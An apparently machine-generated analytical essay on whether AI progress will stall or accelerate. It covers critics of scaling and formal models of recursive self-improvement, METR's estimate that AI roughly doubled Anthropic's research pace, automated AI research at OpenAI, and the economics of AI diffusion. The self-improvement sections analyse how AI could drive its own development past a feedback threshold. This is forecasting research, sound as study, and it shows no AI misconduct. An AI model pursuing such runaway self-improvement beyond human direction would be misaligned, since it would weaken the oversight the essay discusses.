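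The panel does not predict a plateau either. The last takeaway in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

### Earlier predictions of a plateau

People have announced the end of scaling before. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the field, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The essay was mainly about reliability and understanding, but many readers took the title as a forecast that AI progress in general would stall.

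Reports from late 2024 offered better evidence that gains could slow. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that three leading companies had seen smaller improvements than they expected from their next models, and were moving effort from pre-training to fine-tuning and multi-step reasoning. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* recounts that Noam Brown of OpenAI questioned whether anyone would train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars and said, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down."

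These reports were probably right that one method was giving smaller returns for its cost. But they would have been badly wrong as a forecast for AI, because reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models on most of Epoch's measures. The AI100 report describes 2026 in similar terms, which is a reason not to read it as a prediction of stagnation. Still, failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail too. In 2024 developers had a promising substitute that they had barely begun to scale, and they may not always have one.

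### The claim that scaling cannot reach general intelligence

Some critics think that present methods lack something essential, so no amount of data or compute would produce general intelligence. Many researchers seem to agree. In a survey included in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

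About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to Teun van der Weij's summary of the survey. They answered before most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, and it was unclear from the question whether a new training method counts as scaling up a current approach. They also were not asked whether AI would stop improving. The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were mainstream in early 2025, but not of how far the methods of 2026 will go.

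The panel behind the report identified specific weaknesses, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and reasoning about causes, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Three well-known critics have made related arguments.

Marcus's main argument is that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on cases that don't, so they need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. In Fortune (2025), he wrote that the industry had invested around half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and chips would be enough.

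Results in mathematics are strong evidence against the broadest version of this argument. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", published in October 2026, presents a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed one day after the models found the proof. In May, another OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the solutions from their training data. AI also contributes to research beyond famous problems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial contribution.

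But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check proofs. Success there shows that models can go well beyond their training examples, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably in a hospital or a court. Marcus can also fairly point out that the recent gains did not come from more data and chips alone. The turn to reasoning and tools was a change of method, though not quite the one he recommended.

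Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, stresses that language models learn inefficiently. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas the language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over 10,000 times as many. He adds that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through their eyes as a large language model gets from text. He therefore thinks that text is too limited a source and that AI should learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

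The proofs do not refute this argument, because reinforcement learning improves a model through very many graded attempts, while a student may learn from a few. Models are still very inefficient learners by human standards. But events in 2026 undermine the inference that this inefficiency must soon stop them from improving, at least in fields where a computer can supply unlimited practice.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate in models that produce one token at a time, so the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. This argument fails when a model can correct its mistakes, as does the p^k formula for long tasks. If it always held, models would almost never be able to write long proofs.

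Astra's results on François Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test weaken his objection about learning new skills. Even without OpenAI's extra software, Astra adapted to unfamiliar situations much better than earlier models. Its near-perfect score with the software suggests that external memory can make up for part of what a model lacks, at least in a short game.

Critics object that AI agents don't learn on the job the way employees do, and of their objections, this one has held up best in 2026. An employee who has spent six months at a firm knows which records are unreliable and which shortcuts have caused trouble. An agent has to rely on notes, which help only if it records the right things and finds them again.

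### How a missing ability and steady gains can coexist

Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, of which 70 require only written instructions and 30 depend on knowledge that a person builds up over months. At first, an AI agent completes half of the 70 and none of the 30, for a total of 35. Over several years it improves until it completes 90% of the 70, and the total rises to 63. An initial prediction of a plateau would have been wrong, even though the agent never became able to learn from months of experience.

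The critics' forecasts went wrong where they assumed that AI could not improve further without the missing ability. Often it could, because developers had plenty of room to improve everything else. In the example, that room runs out at 70 tasks. Progress would then slow sharply unless developers supplied the missing ability or reorganised the job so that fewer tasks depended on it.

If developers found a way for agents to learn on the job, the remaining 30 tasks could soon come within reach. A persistent gap in ability can therefore hold back the effects of AI for years and then lead to a jump when it closes. Benchmarks may give little warning of this jump if they contain few tasks that require months of experience.

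## Could AI that improves AI create a threshold after all?

Progress could also become abrupt if better AI speeds up AI research, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. People still direct that research, but AI does a growing share of the work. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, is the strongest objection to a future without thresholds, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it might cause discontinuities. The objection requires only that the loop speeds up progress, so it doesn't depend on any definition of AGI.

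In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, because researchers find the easy improvements first, so even fully automated research could slow down. The paper instead examines when AI would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

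### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. A standard economic model of research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI, gives the speed at which A improves:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- R is the amount of research effort.
- λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort produces only twice as much progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
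- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always improves the software by the same percentage. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as A rises.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then supplies proportionally more effort, so R = k·A for some constant k. Putting this into the formula, and writing c for δ·k^λ, gives:

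growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ − β is 0.1, the growth rate rises by 7%, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If λ − β is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
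| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Something outside the model would stop the process before then.

So the model does contain a threshold, but it is in the strength of the feedback rather than the ability of the AI. Crossing it might not cause a noticeable change. When λ − β is 0.1, the software has to become about a thousand times better before progress is twice as fast as at the start. The first three doublings take 2.8 years, compared with 3.2 years when λ − β is −0.1, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. But if λ − β were 1, society would certainly notice, because each doubling would take half as long as the last and the whole series would fit into two years.

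### What the model leaves out

The derivation assumes that AI already does all the research. While people still do some of it, they slow down the rest. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI eventually has to wait for people to finish the tasks it can't do, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. It doesn't require full automation, as long as the human share of the tasks keeps shrinking quickly.

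The simple model also implies that enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort were a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than he does, which is implausible.

A more serious omission is the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, which Tadepalli's own model also leaves out. If testing an idea requires a large training run, adding a million AI researchers will mostly mean that more ideas wait for compute.

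Training also takes time, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model built around a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number equals the extra research productivity that an improvement creates, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing and reaches the next model, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above one, an improvement leads to further improvements that are larger in total, and if it is below one, the effects die out.

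The gains cannot compound faster than new models arrive, however fast the research goes. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the extra progress from it can double no faster than about every ten months. Burtsev also shows that improvements passing between laboratories could push the whole industry over the threshold even if no single laboratory has crossed it.

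Finally, A is a single number, but AI might get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would affect the economy less than the mathematics implies, at least until researchers found a way to apply it to other work.

### Estimates of the feedback

Both economic papers estimate which side of the threshold AI research is on. Tadepalli's condition is that two returns, one for capability and one for efficiency, must both exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations.

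That leaves the question almost entirely open. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms become more efficient, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress had an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive, and estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Because these gains compound, a 15% gain per point multiplies research productivity by 16 over 20 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while a 9% gain multiplies it by less than 6. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of how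 much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI research inside a leading laboratory comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining it at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

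METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's finding. The estimate covers well-specified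 tasks, and it is unclear how far it extends to messier work.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that part of the speed-up might have come from Anthropic using more compute than the trend, in which case the pace could fall back. METR saw the compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

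Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

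The redactions matter because Anthropic's public account sounded more definite than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

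Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the feedback may still be too weak to sustain itself. AI might have doubled the speed of research once, with each further improvement adding less than the one before. Burtsev argues more generally that rapid progress can occur below his threshold, and that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. METR's estimate shows that the loop now has a sizeable effect, which a threshold of this kind requires, but it does not measure λ − β.

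### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to account for all the extra speed. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not increase, labour has to rise fourfold to double the rate of discovery.

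Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for algorithms (3-fold a year) and hardware (3.75-fold) lead to a similar number, even without that allowance. At those rates, doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast, and 3.2 squared is about 10.

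This result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The same calculation gives a labour speed-up of 2.8 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 29 if it is three times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, but such reports are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Someone asked about a big new model may think first of the tasks it made much faster, even though the tasks it didn't speed up can still delay everything else.

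Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that even a fourfold speed-up of all activities, including meetings and thinking, is very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code is as good as before, eight times as much of it still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree.

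### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that people direct and that can carry out well-defined pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced person busy for several days. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day.

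These figures measure how much agents run, including on failed attempts, rather than how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 workdays show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown considerably too. In OpenAI's November data, agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which also suggests that they are capable assistants but still need supervision.

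In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind this estimate, so they may share blind spots with the model they rated.

A quarter of the work is a lot after six months, but its direct effect on speed is modest. If the tasks follow one another, and AI finishes its 26% instantly while people do the rest as before, the project takes 74% of the original time, which makes it 1.35 times as fast. If AI accounts for most of the acceleration that METR found, it must also be speeding up the work that people lead. By the same arithmetic, the last tasks to be automated could matter most. Going from 80% to 90% automation would double the maximum speed, from five times the original to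 ten.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Writing code is only part of research. If AI could run any experiment but could not tell which ones were worth running, people would remain the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and defending a model against malicious prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the score.

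For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. Everyone had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the best human attempts is probably real but could be small.

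The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn compare only the quality of the final result, where performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have improved much more in how quickly they reach good solutions than in how good their final solutions are. Saving experimental compute may matter most for the feedback loop, since compute is often scarce, but a laboratory that needs an entirely new idea would care more about the final result.

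The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback. Models do much worse on a harder kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgments of which of two AI safety research proposals was better with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Human researchers would agree about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

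The contrast fits the wider pattern of AI improving faster on tasks whose results can be checked. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic asked its models to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast less than a year later, but nobody thinks research as a whole sped up that much. AI could do nearly all of the optimisation work while people still decide which research directions should get a year's compute.

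### Reasons the loop might fade

"From AGI to ASI", by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats very fast growth as a serious possibility but not the default. It describes four ways AI could go from human level to superintelligence, which it characterises as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers could scale up AGI, discover a new paradigm, or combine many AI systems into a collective, or AI could improve itself recursively. These could all happen at once, so a weak feedback loop from self-improvement would not rule out rapid progress by another route.

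They object to the idea of a singularity because growth in finite systems normally meets resistance and follows an S-curve, though they think nobody knows when that resistance would set in for automated AI research. If progress does continue, they expect several transformative changes as AI contributes to different sciences and technologies, and they doubt that there will be a single step change when AGI arrives. On that view, even with a very strong feedback loop, no single day would mark the transition.

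Adding more agents may also increase progress less than proportionally. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents produce ten times as much progress. Agents working at the same time cannot use results that the others have not yet produced. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. TasteVal's human comparison does not test this effect, because each participant ran one experiment at a time.

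Naam's analysis of data from OpenAI and Google suggests that agents reach 80% reliability only on short research tasks. If people have to check and correct the rest of the agents' work, each additional agent creates work for a human. This is a strong reason not to count each agent as a researcher, but it weakens as agents get better at checking their own work.

Burtsev's model suggests that a real acceleration could still end. As researchers use up the opportunities within one approach, further gains become harder, and the reproduction number eventually falls below one. A new approach could then raise it again. Progress might therefore come in spurts, each of which looks like the start of an explosion to people living through it.

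Companies could also slow the loop on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But limits on a single model may not slow the loop much. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

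### Forecasts in 2026

Most forecasts that changed during 2026 moved earlier. At the start of the year, *METR Time Horizons* put the median time to AGI at three years, even though it expected the pace of improvement to slow. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the date it set in October 2025. In November, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's estimates of the share of research that Claude leads and found that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027, as Mowshowitz reports.

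These dates refer to different events, so comparing them gives little evidence of how much opinion has changed. Comparing one model's forecasts before and after new evidence is more informative. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a model of AI progress that gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into it, the median moved to late 2028, and the chance that better research judgment alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that eight short tasks represent AI research and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

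METR's assessment surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz saw little new in the result, but Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

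An extrapolation like that assumes the feedback is already above the threshold, which is the point in dispute. These forecasters also follow the leading laboratories unusually closely and often share assumptions. In the AAAI's 2025 survey, most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Given how far METR's result differed from Greenblatt's expectation, it seems reasonable to take dates before 2030 seriously without planning as though one of them were correct.

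### Signs of an approaching threshold

The clearest sign that AI is speeding up its own improvement would be algorithms improving at a rising rate while compute and the number of researchers stay roughly constant. Faster progress on benchmarks would not be enough, because more chips or more staff could cause it. Growing companies rarely keep these inputs constant, so outsiders would need to know how much each one contributed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

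With such data, economists could track the return on each ECI point. A rise from 9% towards 15% would be a warning, although the exact threshold depends on the model. They could also compare successive generations of AI. If each generation shortens the development of the next by more than the previous one did, after allowing for extra compute, the feedback is getting stronger.

Changes in which work people still do would help show whether the human bottleneck is disappearing. If it were, agents at OpenAI would need fewer interventions on tasks that take a day or more, and would begin to decide what to research. In tests like TasteVal, the quality of the final results would start to accelerate along with the speed of reaching them. Models would also have to judge research proposals about as well as experienced researchers do.

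Some observations would be evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. If the number of agents and experiments kept growing while algorithms improved no faster, researchers would probably be running into duplication, a shortage of compute or harder problems. If Anthropic's progress fell back towards its earlier rate after a year or two, even with AI leading most of the research, that would be good evidence that automating research had produced only one boost.

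## How quickly do better models change the economy?

Faster AI research can raise output in hospitals, shops or tax offices only after people there start using the resulting technology. This spread into everyday use is called diffusion. If diffusion is slow, even a sudden gain in capability may change society gradually.

### The steps between a model and higher output

In their newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The stages are building a model, turning it into a product, individual users learning to use it, and changes to organisations and laws.

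Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims for damaged cars. A laboratory trains a model that can compare a repair estimate with photographs. A software company connects the model to the insurer's records and tests how often it would pay a fraudulent claim. Claims handlers then learn which of its answers they need to check. These steps give the insurer little more than quicker paperwork. The large saving comes when it reorganises the department so that handlers see only disputed claims, and for that it may need new contracts with repair shops and a regulator's consent. A better model helps a great deal with comparing estimates and photographs, somewhat with connecting and testing the software, and hardly at all with reorganising the department.

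Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so they tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and what they produce with it.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

Electricity is their main historical example. Narayanan told O'Reilly that electrifying factories brought little advantage at first. Owners typically replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts, belts and floor plan. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and retrained workers and managers. About forty years passed between the first power stations of the early 1880s and the productivity boom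 in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

Computing and the internet also took decades to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that the internet barely affected GDP. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, but it was transformative because it lasted. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year more than triples in fifty years.

They expect some obstacles to be worse for AI than for earlier software, which has already sped up the parts of a job that were easy to speed up. The remaining parts are often slow for legal or organisational reasons. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In competitive fields such as law, AI may also lead both sides to do more work to keep up with each other, with little gain to society.

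History is good evidence that an invention does not raise output on its own. It is weaker evidence of how long AI will take to raise output, because much of the delay with electricity came from wiring cities and rebuilding factories, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own.

### Is AI spreading faster?

By some measures, AI is clearly spreading quickly. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53% adoption within three years of ChatGPT's release, well above what the personal computer and the internet had reached after the same time. In 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used some form of AI in at least one part of their business, up from 78% a year earlier.

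Adoption figures depend heavily on who counts as a user. A separate Microsoft estimate put adoption in the United States at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, the 24th highest in the world, compared with 61% in Singapore.

Revenue has grown quickly too. By early 2026, annualized revenue was about $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 billion at Anthropic. After passing $1 billion, OpenAI's revenue grew faster than Uber's or Moderna's had. But the two companies' combined revenue, some of it from abroad, equaled only about 0.15% of US GDP.

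Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but access does not show how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

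In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked) at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The calculation implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in which people use it.

Businesses show the same contrast between wide and deep use. According to Stanford HAI, for nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations had scaled up AI agents in 2025, and most reported no agent use.

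These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of 2025, but the example of reasoning models also counts against them. Their own newsletter acknowledges that use of the reasoning mode rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose it automatically. That product change let millions of people use it without changing their habits. Agents may remove other obstacles in a similar way, for instance by writing the software that connects a model to a company's old records. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Licensing rules and clinical trials would remain, but together these two possibilities make forty years a doubtful default estimate for office work.

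### What a falling price can do

Cheaper AI should also speed up adoption. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

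By their comparison, the 13-fold yearly fall across all five benchmarks is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as the fall for electricity in the century up to 1973. The rate is 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

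Other estimates of the price decline are smaller. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore pay more every year.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from the posted prices of thousands of models. The index falls by at most about half each year, far more slowly than Roodman and Bye's measure. One likely reason is that Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and most customers do not switch to it at once. Zhu also did not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, because reasoning models use more tokens per task. The price of a completed task is closer to an employer's real cost than the price of a token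 or a test answer.

Even if the price of computation falls 13-fold every year, further falls soon save very little if people have to check the work. Suppose a job takes $1,000 of computation and $50 of an employee's time to review. The total cost drops to $127 after one year, $56 after two, and just over $50 after three, when nearly all of it is for the review.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

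The same thing happens with time. Let f be the share of a process's original time that goes to steps AI can take over, and let s be how many times faster AI does those steps. If the steps follow one another, then:

speed of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does its steps instantly, the f/s term disappears and the process runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast, as in the earlier calculation for AI research. Automating steps that take half the time therefore at most doubles the speed of the process.

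Suppose AI instantly takes over another tenth of the original work every year:

| Year | Share automated | Speed compared with the start | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 times | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times | 100% |

Capability improves at the same pace throughout, but the process takes five years to double in speed and then speeds up another fivefold over the next four. Someone who judged AI by its results in year three would see little reason to prepare for year nine. A society can therefore change abruptly even when the technology improves steadily.

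This late surge depends on AI automating the remaining steps at the same rate, which may not happen. The last steps are likely to be the hardest to automate, and some may be hard for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a law that requires a doctor's signature. If automation stops at 70%, the process never gets beyond 3.3 times its original speed.

Human review also lowers the maximum speedup. If people need a fifth of the original time to check each step that AI takes over, automating 90% of the process makes it only 3.6 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it five times as fast. To go faster than that, the organisation has to trust the AI enough to check less.

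A large gain on one task can produce only a moderate gain overall. In Stanford HAI's summary of its 2026 index, doctors at several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time writing notes when AI drafted them. If a doctor spends a quarter of the day on notes, an 83% reduction frees about a fifth of the day. She could then see 26% more patients, if the clinic has enough rooms and nurses.

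Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes almost free, and half on care, housing and meals, which it cannot make cheaper. If they want both in fixed proportions, and workers can move freely into producing the second half, people can have at most twice as much of everything. The gain is larger if they are willing to replace expensive things with cheap ones, such as playing a computer game instead of going to a restaurant. Robots that could do physical work would raise this limit much more, but robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks in Stanford HAI's data.

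### Why growth estimates differ so much

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known low estimate in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He used a result from growth accounting:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by value, was exposed to AI, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14%, total factor productivity (the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital) would rise by about 0.7% over the whole decade.

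The method is sound for small changes, but its inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision done before reasoning models and agents, and the cost saving came from early experiments with language models. If AI instead affected 30% of the work and cut its cost by 30%, the formula would give 9%. The formula also leaves out new products and faster science.

The formula is nearly accurate for small changes, but it stops working when automation is nearly complete. If AI made 90% of all work free, the formula would give a gain of 90%. Productivity would actually rise tenfold, because the same output would cost a tenth as much to produce. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect little growth and those who expect explosive growth is therefore about how close automation will get to 100%, and how soon.

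Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, allows it to get all the way. Spending on compute and research increases the share of tasks that AI can do, automation raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into more compute. In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can do every task, this limit disappears, and the growth rate of output settles at roughly:

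growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − share of equipment that wears out

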